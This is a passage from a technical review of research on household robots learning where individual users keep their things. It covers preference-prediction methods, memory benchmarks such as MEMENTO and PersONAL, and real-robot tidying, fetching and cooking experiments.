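Guesses fail partly because people have several motives for where they put things, and a stranger can work out only some of them. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) proposed four in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*: the object fits well in the space, the person uses it often and wants it within reach, it goes with other things used for the same task, or most people would expect to find it there. They had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rate statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". The answers supported treating the four as separate motives.

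Fashae and colleagues used a language model to estimate what most people would expect. Surveys of other people's kitchens don't include personal habits, such as reaching for one particular mug every morning. Their planner gives each motive a score between 0 and 1, multiplies it by how much this person cares about that motive, and looks for the arrangement with the highest total. This lets the robot explain why it put the mugs by the kettle, and the owner can correct that reason as well as where the mugs go.

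### Learning one person's shelves from other people's

Other people's arrangements can still help with personal knowledge, because people's habits tend to come in clusters. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Robot, Organize my Shelves!*, borrowed a method called collaborative filtering from the websites that recommend films. Such a site predicts whether a customer will like a film from the ratings of customers with similar taste. Abdo and colleagues replaced the films with pairs of groceries, and a rating says whether a person would keep the two on the same shelf (1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe, 0 for no). A small invented example shows the idea:

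| Same shelf? | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt and pepper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sugar and tuna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee and honey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tea and sugar | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |

Collaborative filtering would predict a rating close to 0 for Dee on tea and sugar, because Dee separates coffee from honey, as Ben does, and Ben also separates tea from sugar. The average of the other three ratings for tea and sugar is 0.67, which would instead put them together on Dee's shelf. The first two rows don't help with this prediction because everyone gives the same answer in them.

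The predicted rating of pair *i* by person *j* is a sum of four terms:

r̂ᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how much more often than average people keep this pair together, and bⱼ is how much this person tends to group things in general. The last term captures taste by multiplying each of three numbers that describe the pair (sᵢ) by the matching number for the person (tⱼ) and adding up the results. The program chooses all these values to fit the known ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values so that a few answers don't have too much influence.

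The robot then has to use the ratings to assign items to shelves, but the ratings can conflict. Someone may want pasta next to both rice and tomato sauce, but not want rice next to tomato sauce. The program links every two items with a strength equal to their predicted rating, then groups the items so that the total strength of the links between different groups is as low as possible.

Abdo and colleagues collected ratings from more than 1,200 people for 179 pairs of groceries. Each person rated only about 30 pairs, so 84 percent of the possible ratings were missing. Given 20 of a new person's ratings, the method predicted the rest with an F-score of 0.63, compared with 0.45 for predicting the average rating for everyone. (An F-score combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Eight well-chosen ratings were almost as good as 20,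 so a robot could ask each new person for fewer.

The researchers also tested the program on a robot. Fifteen people had arranged 17 groceries on up to six shelves, and in each of 25 runs the robot had to put two of the items back. It chose the right shelf for 82 percent of them. This was a fairly easy test, because the other 15 items were already in place and the researchers told the robot what they were. For items that no one had rated, the program looked for similar products in the category trees of online shops. In the grocery survey, this failed for bread and candy because none of the trees connected them to anything in the table.

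Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, wanted exact positions as well as groups. Their program, NeatNet, takes a scene that a person has arranged and compresses it into a short list of numbers, the preference vector. A second part of the program rebuilds the scene from this vector. Because the vector is so short, it has to capture habits that affect many objects at once. When the researchers plotted the vectors for a dining table, left-handed and right-handed people fell into separate clusters, though the program had not been given anyone's handedness. For unfamiliar objects, NeatNet relies on how similarly people use the objects' names in text, so it treats a laptop as similar to a computer and a keyboard.

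Kapelyukh and Johns trained NeatNet on simulated scenes that 67 people had arranged, and tested it on eight others. When it added a missing cup, fork, knife or plate to a table, its placement was on average 2.6 centimetres from where the person had put the object, compared with 10.4 centimetres for the training users' average position. For the plate, though, the average position was slightly more accurate, presumably because nearly everyone puts the plate in the same place. The eight people also rated tidiness out of 10, giving their own arrangements 8.5 and NeatNet's versions of the same scenes 8.8. Eight raters are too few to support a firm conclusion from that difference, and all the objects were in plain view, unlike those in closed kitchen cupboards.

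### Reading a half-full refrigerator

A group at Georgia Tech tried to work without ratings or earlier examples. If the pantry already has cereal on one shelf and pasta on another, a new box of oatmeal probably goes with the cereal. Georgia Tech's *New Robot Learns Object Arrangement Preferences Without User Input* describes how doctoral student Kartik Ramachandruni chose this problem while looking for something others had overlooked in a crowded field.

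The resulting program, ConSOR, takes as input what each object is and which container it is in. It gets the object's meaning from ConceptNet, a hand-built database. A neural network places every object at a point in an abstract space, and training pulls together objects that should end up in the same container and pushes the others apart. The robot then puts each new object into the container whose contents are, on average, closest to it in that space.

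In *ConSOR*, Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (2023) report that their program got 98 to 100 percent of test scenes entirely right when it had trained on the same kinds of object, and 91 to 100 percent when the objects were new to it. With familiar objects, Abdo's method got about 90 percent right on three of the four ways of organising that they tested. It failed completely on the fourth, in which each container gets one of everything, like a set of lunch boxes. GPT-3 got no more than 61 percent right with either kind of object. But the researchers had generated all the scenes from four fixed rules, which are more consistent than people are, so a program could do very well by working out which rule applied.

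Two years later, the same laboratory tested this. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people each arrange six sets of objects in a picture of a pantry, refrigerator, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. They hid part of an arrangement and had the older methods and several newer ones put the missing objects back:

| Method | What it learns the person's habits from | Objects on the right surface |
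|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Earlier arrangements and current contents | 59% |
| APRICOT, without its questions to the user | Earlier arrangements and current contents | 53% |
| TidyBot, adapted | One earlier arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current contents | 37% |
| Abdo's collaborative filtering | Earlier arrangements | 28% |
| NeatNet | Earlier arrangements | 28% |

ConSOR's success rate dropped from nearly every scene to little more than a third of the objects, even though it had trained on other people's arrangements from the same collection. The top three methods all use GPT-4 and had no such training. (TidyBot, which was built for a real robot, comes up again with the laboratory experiments.) NeatNet scored low partly because it had to learn each piece of furniture separately from a handful of people. The order of the table still makes sense, because the best methods combine a language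 model's general household knowledge with two kinds of evidence about the person. ContextSortLM also keeps a list of acceptable places for each kind of object rather than just one.

With a score of 59 percent, the owner may still accept some of the other 41 percent. When 108 people judged some of the results, they tolerated most differences in placement, but they minded when the robot put something irrelevant on an easy-to-reach shelf or in a spot with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer.

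These tests are also unrealistic because every object has to go somewhere. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) let the robot leave an object alone if it doesn't belong in this person's room. A small model, trained only on that person's arrangements, makes the easy decisions on an ordinary processor, and a language model gets only the doubtful ones. This also avoids sending most of the information about the home to an outside company. Collin and Ayub report better results than earlier methods based on language models. However, their new test set covers 30 imaginary people, including some who keep everything within low reach, and a language model invented where they put things. Collin and Ayub warn that no one has checked these preferences against real ones.

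### What pictures and ratings leave out

A picture of a kitchen records one day, so it can't show whether the coffee mug in the refrigerator is a habit or an accident. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that this kind of stray object easily misleads ContextSortLM. A picture also can't show that the family moved the spices last month, or that someone with a bad shoulder has been moving things down from the top shelf one at a time. Detecting these habits and changes would require observing the same home repeatedly.

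The methods also assume that a set of shelves has one owner. Each column of the ratings table stands for one person, but the arrangement in a shared kitchen may reflect whoever unloaded the groceries last. If Ana and Ben move in together, the robot can't satisfy both of them about the tea and sugar, and averaging their ratings gives "maybe". Arrangements also don't show some facts about belongings, such as ownership and emotional value. *EgoAsk* (2026) includes both in what a robot should know about objects, and the robot generally has to ask about them (see the section on asking and teaching).

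None of these datasets includes the supply room of a care facility. Where things are kept there probably depends more on deliveries, hygiene rules and locked cabinets than on anyone's taste, so a robot trained on kitchens may guess badly about where the gloves are. Shelf labels could make up for that if they exist and staff follow them. A resident's own room is more like a home, but caregivers may put things away there too, in which case the arrangement reflects their habits as much as the resident's.

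The data also cover a limited range of cultures. Abdo and colleagues name cultural background as one source of people's preferences, yet the annotators in the Stored Household Item Challenge came from two English-speaking countries, and Fashae and colleagues required their participants to be proficient in English. Americans keep eggs in the refrigerator, for example, while many Europeans keep them on the counter or in a cupboard, so a robot that had learned from American kitchens would first look for eggs in the wrong place in many European homes.

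## Simulation tests of remembering a user's things and habits

A robot that has worked in one home for a month can remember where the eggs are, because it has fetched them before. When someone asks for "my usual breakfast", it still has to find the right memory and act on it. Researchers mostly test this ability in simulators, which are programs that imitate a home and the objects in it.

When a real robot brings the wrong mug, the cause may be its memory, its vision or its grip. In a simulator, researchers can give the robot a perfect description of every object and make every grasp succeed, so most of the remaining failures come from memory or reasoning. They can also replay the same month with a different memory system, which isn't possible in a real home.

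### MEMENTO

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents MEMENTO, a test with 438 episodes in 12 simulated scenes. A simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, has to move objects to the right places. A language model plans the robot's actions from text descriptions instead of camera images.

In the 201 episodes of the first stage, the instruction contains everything the robot needs. In one episode, the user asks for the cup on the kitchen table, a white mug with a fancy handle, and adds that it is their coffee mug. The robot stores the instruction in its episodic memory, along with its steps, written reasoning and observations.

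The second stage repeats the 201 tasks, but the user gives much less information, asking only for "my favourite mug" or "my remote work setup". The researchers put similar objects next to many of the right ones, so the robot can't just pick up the first cup it sees. In another 36 episodes, a single request depends on two earlier episodes. The robot receives five records of past episodes with each request, and the researchers made sure these always included the ones it needed.

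| Language model | Success with full instructions | With one memory needed | With two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 35.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.2% | 27.4% | 5.6% |

Four undergraduates who worked from the same five records completed all 20 tasks they tried, so the records contain enough information. GPT-4o's lead over Claude is less certain. The researchers dropped 31 episodes that GPT-4o had failed five times in a row, because those might have been impossible or unclear, but they didn't do the same for any other model.

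Most of the drop came from routines and preferred arrangements. When the models only had to recognise an object, such as a graduation gift from a grandmother, they did nearly as well as with full instructions. Both kinds of task involved about the same number of objects and places, so having more to move doesn't explain why routines were harder. In 30 tasks, GPT-4o's success rate also fell from 90.0 to 73.3 percent when users hinted at a routine instead of naming it, for example by mentioning that they were about to have their afternoon tea.

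### Common sense against personal knowledge

Kwon and colleagues identify three causes of failure. One is too much information. Every model did worse when given more records, although the models could usually still find the right fact. When asked only which personal fact a request depended on, GPT-4o answered correctly 98 percent of the time with five records and 96 percent with 20. But it could still leave that fact out of its plan. Similarly, the Claude models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested behaved well in writing but worse in a simulated kitchen.

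Another cause is difficulty in combining two memories. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a task with two parts offers two chances to fail. If GPT-4o gets one part right 85.1 percent of the time, it should get two independent parts right 72 percent of the time (0.851 × 0.851), or in 26 of the 36 tasks. It completed 23, and a gap of three could be chance. Llama 3.1 70B completed 3 tasks where the same calculation predicts 16, so it clearly had trouble combining memories. GPT-4o also had trouble when a request needed three memories, completing 22 percent of 41 such tasks against a predicted 62 percent.

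The third cause is that the models fell back on common sense when it conflicted with the user's habits. One user kept toys on a bench for "playtime", but the robot put them on the table in the TV room. This can go unnoticed for a while because common sense is often right. For another user's "afternoon refresh setup", the robot guessed a jug and a cup, which happened to be correct.

In one failed test, a user asked the robot to set up the candle for a cozy evening. The robot went to the TV room, found the candle on a table and picked it up. In its written reasoning, it then looked for "a suitable surface in the tv room", and it chose the TV table. It failed because this user's routine was to put the candle on a chair first and then on a table. The user had explained this in an earlier episode, but the robot did not refer to that episode in its reasoning.

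Most people would have been happy with the candle on the TV table. Moving a candle to a chair and then to the table is an odd routine, and it probably comes from how the researchers made the test. They took tidying tasks from an older benchmark and had GPT-4o invent a habit to explain each one. Some of the conflicts in MEMENTO are therefore likely to be stranger than those in a real home, though toys on a bench are ordinary.

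The same conflict affects searching. In *User-Centric Object Navigation*, Wang, Zhu and Dong (2026) placed objects around simulated homes according to the user's habits, such as leaving the coffee beans by the kettle. Search programs that relied on common sense did worse than in ordinary tests. Most improved when they received a list of the user's habits, and they improved further when a separate step first picked out the habits relevant to the missing object. The full list ran to hundreds of habits, so this fits the finding about too much information.

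### A user profile beside the record of events

Shortening the records didn't help. When Kwon and colleagues replaced them with summaries in a set of 30 tasks, GPT-4o's success rate stayed at 83.3 percent, and the small Llama model's fell from 63.3 to 43.3 percent. Keeping only the original instruction, which still contained the personal fact, cut GPT-4o's rate to 50.0 percent. The full records apparently also serve as worked examples of how to carry out a task, which a robot loses if it keeps only the facts.

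The researchers therefore kept the episodic memory and added a separate user profile, a network of linked entries on three levels. The user is at the top. The middle level holds information about the user, under the user's own names for it, such as "James' living room play setup". The lowest level holds the objects, places and steps involved, with links that put the steps in order, such as moving the toy vehicle from the bedroom to the living room and then putting it on the couch. When James says something new, a language model looks for matching entries and either changes one or adds one. If he wants a mug added to his morning routine, the program can update that entry without changing the record of past mornings.

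All four models completed more tasks when they received five profile entries alongside the five records, whether a request needed one memory or two. The researchers describe the gains as substantial, and the largest were for routines. The records already contained the same facts, so the improvement probably came from stating them briefly and in one place.

The profile handled all ten habits that users described in new words, but in 5 of 20 cases it failed to recognise a familiar object or place under another name. For example, it made a new entry for a "mouse mat" when it already had one for a "mouse pad". After a year of ordinary conversation, a profile could contain several entries for the same mug, and the robot might update only one of them.

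MEMENTO also makes it easy to find the right record, even without the researchers' guarantee. The robot searches only the records from the same home, about 17 on average (201 episodes across 12 homes), which a busy household robot could collect in a day or two. An ordinary text search missed the right record 3.5 percent of the time when it returned five records and 13.9 percent of the time when it returned three.

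### Finding Lily's backpack

To find Lily's backpack, a robot needs to know which backpack is hers and then get to it. *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,020 test episodes of this kind, set in scans of more than 30 homes. Each comes with a written description of who owns what. In the easy episodes each person owns one object, in the medium ones people can own several, and in the hard ones they also share objects. The robot has 500 steps and can't ask questions.

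The best search program succeeded in 38 percent of easy episodes, 20 percent of hard ones and 29 percent overall. People steering through the same homes succeeded 64 percent of the time, or 86 percent if they had seen a map first. They got the same description of who owned what with or without the map, so the 22-point difference measures how much knowing the home helps someone who already knows who owns what.

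Unlike MEMENTO, PersONAL doesn't give the robot perfect vision, so its scores are harder to interpret. A language model could work out that "Linda's clothes" meant the green jacket in the closet, but the software that recognises objects in images often failed when given a long description. The low scores reflect problems with vision and search at least as much as problems with understanding ownership.

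In a second version, the robot explores the home before it is told who owns what, and then has to point to the object on its own map. The best program pointed to within a metre of the object in 25 percent of easy cases and 15 percent of hard ones. People scored 95 and 83 percent. In a trial with a real robot in an office, the program located 5 of 15 objects. Its map held only one numerical summary for each square metre, which is coarse for an object the size of a backpack.

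### Corrections and changes of mind

Ownership never changes in PersONAL, but preferences in a real home do, and an outdated fact can be worse than none. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Kate, who wants her favourite drink. The robot has no preference stored for her, so it asks, and she says Coke. The next day it brings Coke, but Kate explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but Kate now prefers coffee and corrects it again. The robot stores each answer or correction as a short note, and rewrites an old note if the new one is about the same thing.

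The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users. The robot learned from 30 requests per user and took a test without any help. The researchers then changed the users' preferences, let the robot learn again, and gave it a second test.

| What the robot learned from | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Answers to its own questions | 54.1% | 35.7% |
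| Users' corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the robot that learned only by asking did worse than the one with no memory. Once it had a note about somebody's favourite drink, it no longer treated the request as ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept fetching the old drink. User corrections work even when the robot is not uncertain. Storing how sure the robot is might also help. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model keep a ranked list of what the user may want, though only within a single conversation.

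The robot with no memory did better on the second test than on the first, which suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess. This makes the combined method look a little steadier than it was, since its lead over the robot with no memory shrank from 38 points to 24.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose a user makes T requests, a fraction γ of them are unclear to the robot, and the user's preferences change K times. The robot asks k questions about each unclear request, each with m equally likely answers. The expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than

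K + γ × T / mᵏ

A question with m possible answers divides the remaining possibilities by m, and each change of preference causes one mistake before the user corrects the robot. Ignoring constant factors, if 100 of 300 requests are unclear, one question with four possible answers leaves about 25 mistakes and a second reduces that to about 6, plus one for each change of preference. Without corrections, the robot keeps making mistakes after a change, and their number grows in proportion to the number of requests.

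The proof assumes that the user's correction after the first mistake reveals the right choice, and that the robot learns everything it needs from that one correction. In the test, even the best robot failed about 30 percent of the time. Real users will often say nothing when the robot makes a mistake, and the modest resident in the Slovenian care home, for example, would probably keep drinking the Coke.

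### Predicting a routine

A robot could also learn a routine by watching, and put the cereal bowl out before anyone asks. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, Patel and Chernova (2022) trained a neural network on the changing positions of household objects to predict where the person would need them next. Their data covered five simulated households for more than 50 days. The network correctly predicted the locations of 11.1 percent more objects than the best earlier method.

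Tests on recordings compare a robot's predictions with what a person did alone, so they don't show how the person would react if the robot moved an object. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) retested two programs with a simulated user who reacts. GPT-4o mini determined whether the user would accept what the robot had done, undo it, or move the object somewhere else. The F-score of SLaTe-PRO (2023) fell from 0.634 on recordings to 0.216 with the simulated user, and that of STREAK (2025) fell from 0.677 to 0.002.

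SLaTe-PRO saved the user about 2 percent of their actions. STREAK added 160 actions for every 100 the user would have taken alone, and GPT-4o mini added about 175 when it ran the robot by itself. Errors led to more errors. When the robot put a bowl in the wrong place, it changed the room and the user had to put the bowl back. Every five days, the program retrained on a history that included both moves.

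The researchers' new program, GAP, saved 18 percent. It uses a language model to group movements into goals, such as a cereal breakfast, and learns the order in which the user usually does each one. It then estimates what the user is doing and what comes next. Before moving anything, it checks how often the user has kept or undone that placement, and it waits for a while after a rejection. Even a program given all the user's future moves saved only 44 percent, because a robot can't act before the user does when actions follow each other quickly.

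The worst figures depend heavily on how GPT-4o mini plays an annoyed householder. With a scripted user who carried on with the routine, STREAK saved 20 percent of actions. A real person would surely have switched the robot off long before the 160th extra action. Both older programs lost more than half their F-score even with the scripted user, so that result is more reliable.

### Tests with newer models

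The language models in MEMENTO are several generations old, and there seems to be no published rerun with current ones. The closest is *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), which tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 Flash. A robot tours a simulated home, office, photography studio or clinic, where a user may mention, for example, which mug is theirs. Later the robot must answer a question or submit a complete plan using only its stored memory.

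With Gemini, the robot solved 3 of the 53 tasks without a memory and all 53 when the researchers wrote out the necessary facts. With memories it stored itself, it solved 39 percent using text notes alone and 75 percent using notes, camera images and a record of where objects were. The best result was 57 percent for GPT 5.6 Sol and 50 percent for GLM 5.3 Flash.

The perfect score suggests that a current model can use a personal fact if someone states it clearly. MEMENTO's models often failed even when given the right record, but they had to find the fact in a long log, so the comparison is rough. Deciding what to store is still a problem because the robot has to do it before anyone has asked for anything. A note that several mugs were on the counter doesn't help when the user later wants the orange one. Letting the program choose which images to keep lowered its success rate.

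Long histories also still cause problems for simple designs. When Wang, Liu and colleagues joined 10 or 11 tasks into one history, the score for a running transcript with images fell from 68 to 28 percent because the oldest events no longer fitted. A memory made of linked notes scored 72 percent before the change and 71 percent after. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *WorldLines* that robots with long household histories still have difficulty with things they didn't see, facts that later events have replaced, and turning memories into plans.

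Changing preferences are also still hard to handle, at least for software assistants. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 99 sessions over four months, in which each user's preferences changed five times. Systems that searched their stored memories were no better at choosing the preferred behaviour than systems with no memory. A system that kept its notes in files was more accurate, but it applied preferences where they didn't belong, as did the robot that brought Coke to sleepy Kate.

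### Invented users

Language models wrote or played most of the people in these tests. GPT-4o made up the favourite mugs and routines in MEMENTO, and another model played Liang and colleagues' 40 users. Patel and Chernova's households are a partial exception, because they were based on routines that real people supplied. GPT-4 wrote the habits for Wang, Zhu and Dong's search test. The 26 people who checked these habits judged 98.5 percent of them feasible, but the researchers acknowledge that a feasible habit may still be very rare. Liang and colleagues gave their users unconventional preferences so that common sense would fail. The success rates therefore do not estimate how often a robot would be right in a real home, where it would also have to recognise objects and handle them without dropping them.

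Invented users also know what they want from the start, unlike the Midwestern residents who changed their minds after trying a robot. A resident with dementia might correct a robot that was right. If the robot rewrote its notes after every correction, it would lose an accurate fact that the resident may not be able to supply again.

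## Experiments with robots that tidy, fetch, cook and feed

A real robot can use its knowledge of where socks go only if its camera recognises a sock and its gripper holds on to it. Researchers can also test real robots with actual food and people who know how they like it, which they can't do in a simulator.

### Tidying from a few examples

Few people would have the patience to tell a robot where every item goes. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) had a language model work this out using four to ten examples.

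Suppose a user types that the yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, and the dark purple shirt and black shirt go in the closet. The program rewrites these examples as computer code, which is common in language models' training data and easy for other software to read. It then prompts the language model, a version of GPT-3, to complete a final line summarising the examples. The model wrote, "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet." The model then receives this rule with a list of new clothes and chooses a place for each.

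Writing down the rule matters. When the researchers gave the model the same four examples but skipped the summary, it got all four new items wrong:

| New item | With the written rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Black socks | Closet | Drawer |
| White shirt | Drawer | Closet |
| Navy socks | Closet | Drawer |
| Beige shirt | Drawer | Closet |

Without the rule, the model sensibly kept socks in one place and shirts in another, but this user sorts by colour. The simulated robots in MEMENTO made the same kind of mistake when they fell back on common sense.

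Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. It chose the right place for 91.2 percent of objects that weren't among the examples, compared with 78.5 percent when the model didn't first summarize the examples as a rule and 45.6 percent when it had no examples. When a person wrote the rules, the model scored 97.5 percent, so most of the remaining errors came from poor summaries.

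The most common error was a summary that only listed the example objects, which doesn't help with new objects. The model also sometimes merged places, turning "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers", so the robot couldn't tell which drawer to use.

A rule can also fit every example and still be wrong. Someone who keeps work shirts in the closet and everything else in the drawer could have given the same four examples, and the colour rule would put their white work shirt in the drawer. But the rule is a plain sentence, so the user can spot the mistake and correct it.

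### Why the robot put away 85 percent

The researchers then put the rules on a robot with an arm on a wheeled base. Ceiling cameras locate the nearest object on the floor, and the robot drives up to it and takes a close-up picture. An image model called CLIP classifies the object into one of the rule's categories, and the robot carries it to the matching place. The language model derives a second rule in the same way for how to handle objects, such as placing shirts but tossing socks.

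The rule also helps with vision, because CLIP has to choose among only two to five categories. It classified 95.5 percent of the pictures correctly with these categories, but only 70.7 percent when it had to choose from the names of all the objects in the scenario.

In 24 runs with ten objects each, the robot put 85.0 percent of the objects in the right place. The cameras located 92.5 percent of them. Of those, CLIP categorised 95.5 percent correctly, the language model chose the right place and the right way of handling for all of them, and the robot completed 96.2 percent of the movements. Multiplying these figures gives the overall result:

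0.925 × 0.955 × 1.00 × 0.962 = 0.85

The robot put away 85.0 percent of the objects. The language model made no mistakes in the robot's eight scenarios, so every failure came from vision or movement. These scenarios were probably easier to summarise than those in the written test, where the model's rules were right 91.2 percent of the time. With that accuracy, the same robot would have put away about 78 percent of the objects.

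The room also made the robot's task easier. The researchers had programmed in the position of every container, and ceiling cameras tracked the robot using markers it wore, so it started with much of its household-specific knowledge. A home robot would have to find the laundry basket itself, and find it again after someone moved it.

### Tidying since TidyBot

Later programs get more out of each example. ContextSortLM did better than an adapted TidyBot in the pantry and refrigerator tests described earlier. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a program that learns which jobs a person is willing to let a robot do. The program represents household tasks by abstract concepts, such as fragile objects, and uses the person's past feedback to predict what to do with a new task. For example, someone who has told the robot to leave the wine glasses alone probably doesn't want it to move the vase either.

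To spare people the typing, *MEMORA* (2026) has them wear a camera while they do a task. The program turns the video into a memory of which objects they chose and in what order. A Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, then followed one person's choices on a table that also held similar-looking objects. This is a promising way to collect personal knowledge, but the evidence is one successful video for each of two tasks. The researchers also kept the robot's movements fixed to test the plan.

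Robots' physical abilities have improved a lot. According to The Robot Report, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 could enable a humanoid to walk, crouch and stretch to clean up a cluttered room. TidyBot could only grasp things from above. Better movement would have prevented some of its failures, but it doesn't help a robot work out whose jumper is on the floor.

### Fetching something seen earlier

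To fetch an object that is out of sight, a robot needs a searchable record of what it has seen. The Decoder reported on an early system of this kind from Google DeepMind that used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. A user could film a tour of their home on a phone and later ask, "Where did I leave my coaster?" The model searched the video for the coaster, and the robot drove to it.

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 robot tour an unfamiliar kitchen by itself. The vision-language model GPT Astra chose where the robot should go and which views to save. On the way, the robot collected phone video, pictures from a depth camera, and laser scans of the room's shape. Astra then used these to build a digital twin, a 3D copy of the kitchen in a simulator. The robot plans its routes on this copy, and it can look up the saved views (called keyframes) when something is out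 of sight.

In one demonstration, a person says they forgot their medicine and asks the robot to get it and throw out a bad carton. The robot can't see the medicine from where it stands. Astra uses the keyframes to work out which drawer to go to, and the robot walks over, hooks the handle with its right hand and steps backwards to pull the drawer open. It takes out the medicine, hands it over, and throws away the carton with its left hand.

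Throughout, Astra picks from a small library of skills (navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, pick from a drawer) instead of controlling the joints. Each skill reports whether it worked so that Astra can decide what to do next. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* shows why a skill for walking is useful. In its tests, Astra steered a G1 with commands that each moved it forward for at most 1.5 seconds at 0.15 metres per second, or about 22 centimetres, so crossing a four-metre kitchen would take 18 commands.

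HomeBody is probably the closest anyone has come to solving the "bring me a plate" problem with a humanoid. The robot learned about the household by looking around and needed no training in that kitchen. But Huh and colleagues show only two tasks on video and don't report the number of attempts or the failure rate, so it's unclear how reliable the robot is. It is also slow. The clip of it taking something out of a drawer plays at 14 times normal speed and then at four times.

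The demonstration also doesn't test knowledge of individual users. In a shared home, the drawer might hold two people's medicines, and the meaning of "my medicine" would depend on who asked.

*ASENA* (2026) presents four similar demonstrations, also on a G1 and without a premade map. In one, the robot looked at a snack, found a vending machine, checked whether it sold the same snack, and came back with the answer. In another, it fetched a can from a pantry.

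### When someone has moved the object

Neither HomeBody task involves an object that someone moved after the tour, though this would happen daily in a real kitchen. The result depends on how far the object has moved.

It hardly matters if an object has moved a short distance since the robot last saw it. HomeBody's robot uses its memory to decide where to walk, but it grasps the object it sees in its current camera image. The ASENA robot likewise looked for the can again once it had reached the pantry. If somebody has pushed the medicine to the back of the drawer, such a robot should still find it.

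If the medicine is now in the bathroom, the robot wastes some time opening the drawer, but checking the remembered place first is still usually right. In the earlier example of a kitchen with 19 containers, checking the remembered place first is better than searching blindly if the memory is right more than once in 19 times. If the robot can also make a common-sense guess that is right 34 percent of the time, it should try the guess first only when the memory is less reliable than that. If it still hasn't found the medicine, it can search elsewhere or ask.

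The danger is greatest when something similar has replaced the object the robot is looking for. If a partner's tablets are now in the drawer, the robot finds medicine where it expected medicine, so it can't tell that anything has changed as it could if the drawer were empty. It would have to read the label and know whose name to look for.

After the robot finds the medicine in the bathroom, it also has to decide whether to change its record. The bathroom could be the medicine's new place, or someone could have left it there once by mistake. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) addresses a similar problem with habits.

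### Remembering what has been done so far

Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind have mostly worked on shorter-term memory, which lets a robot keep track of a job while doing it. A robot cleaning a kitchen has to remember which cupboard it has already filled, even when the cupboard is behind it.

A robot has to choose its next movement within a few hundred milliseconds, so it can't go through ten minutes of video each time. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a vision-language-action model two memories. One holds recent camera images, up to 18 covering 54 seconds, which helps when the robot's own arm blocks its view or when a grasp has just slipped and it should try another way. The other is a short text that the model rewrites as it works. After picking up a bowl, for example, it adds a few words about the bowl to the note "I placed a plate in the cabinet and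 moved to the counter".

To train the model to write such notes, the researchers gave a language model a list of the steps in a recorded job and whether each had succeeded. They asked it to keep only the information the robot would still need. With both memories, the robot could do jobs that need up to 15 minutes of memory, such as cleaning up a kitchen or making a grilled cheese sandwich.

Physical Intelligence warns that adding a badly designed memory can make a robot perform worse, because the robot may learn coincidental patterns from its training demonstrations. For instance, it might learn to repeat its last action because human demonstrators often repeat theirs.

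The notes are also too brief for fetching things later. In one example, Torne and colleagues shorten a note about a light green, a dark blue and a bright yellow bowl to "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet". That is enough for the robot to finish tidying, but if someone asks for the green bowl the next day, the robot would have a record of which cabinet to open and no record that the green bowl was one of the three. In a talk on this work, *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, Torne (2026) listed longer histories and better compression among the remaining problems.

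Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, emphasise that Google DeepMind's newest planner understands video and can coordinate the parts of a task. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google showed it following its own progress on live video and steering a Spot robot to fetch a snack. The article calls the new models impressive but slow. The video demonstration, like MEM, concerns the job in hand, so it isn't evidence that the robot would remember where the snacks are a week later.

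### Cooking eggs to someone's taste

A robot can't learn how someone likes their eggs by looking round the kitchen. In *Improving Robotic Cooking using Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Junge, Hughes and colleagues had an industrial robot arm make omelettes and adjust the recipe to people's ratings. A person put the eggs in a cracking device, and the robot did the rest. It could vary five things: shakes of salt (0 to 10), shakes of pepper (0 to 10), seconds of whisking (0 to 12), turns of mixing in the pan (0 to 10), and cooking time (210 to 510 seconds). People rated flavour, appearance and texture from 0 to 10.

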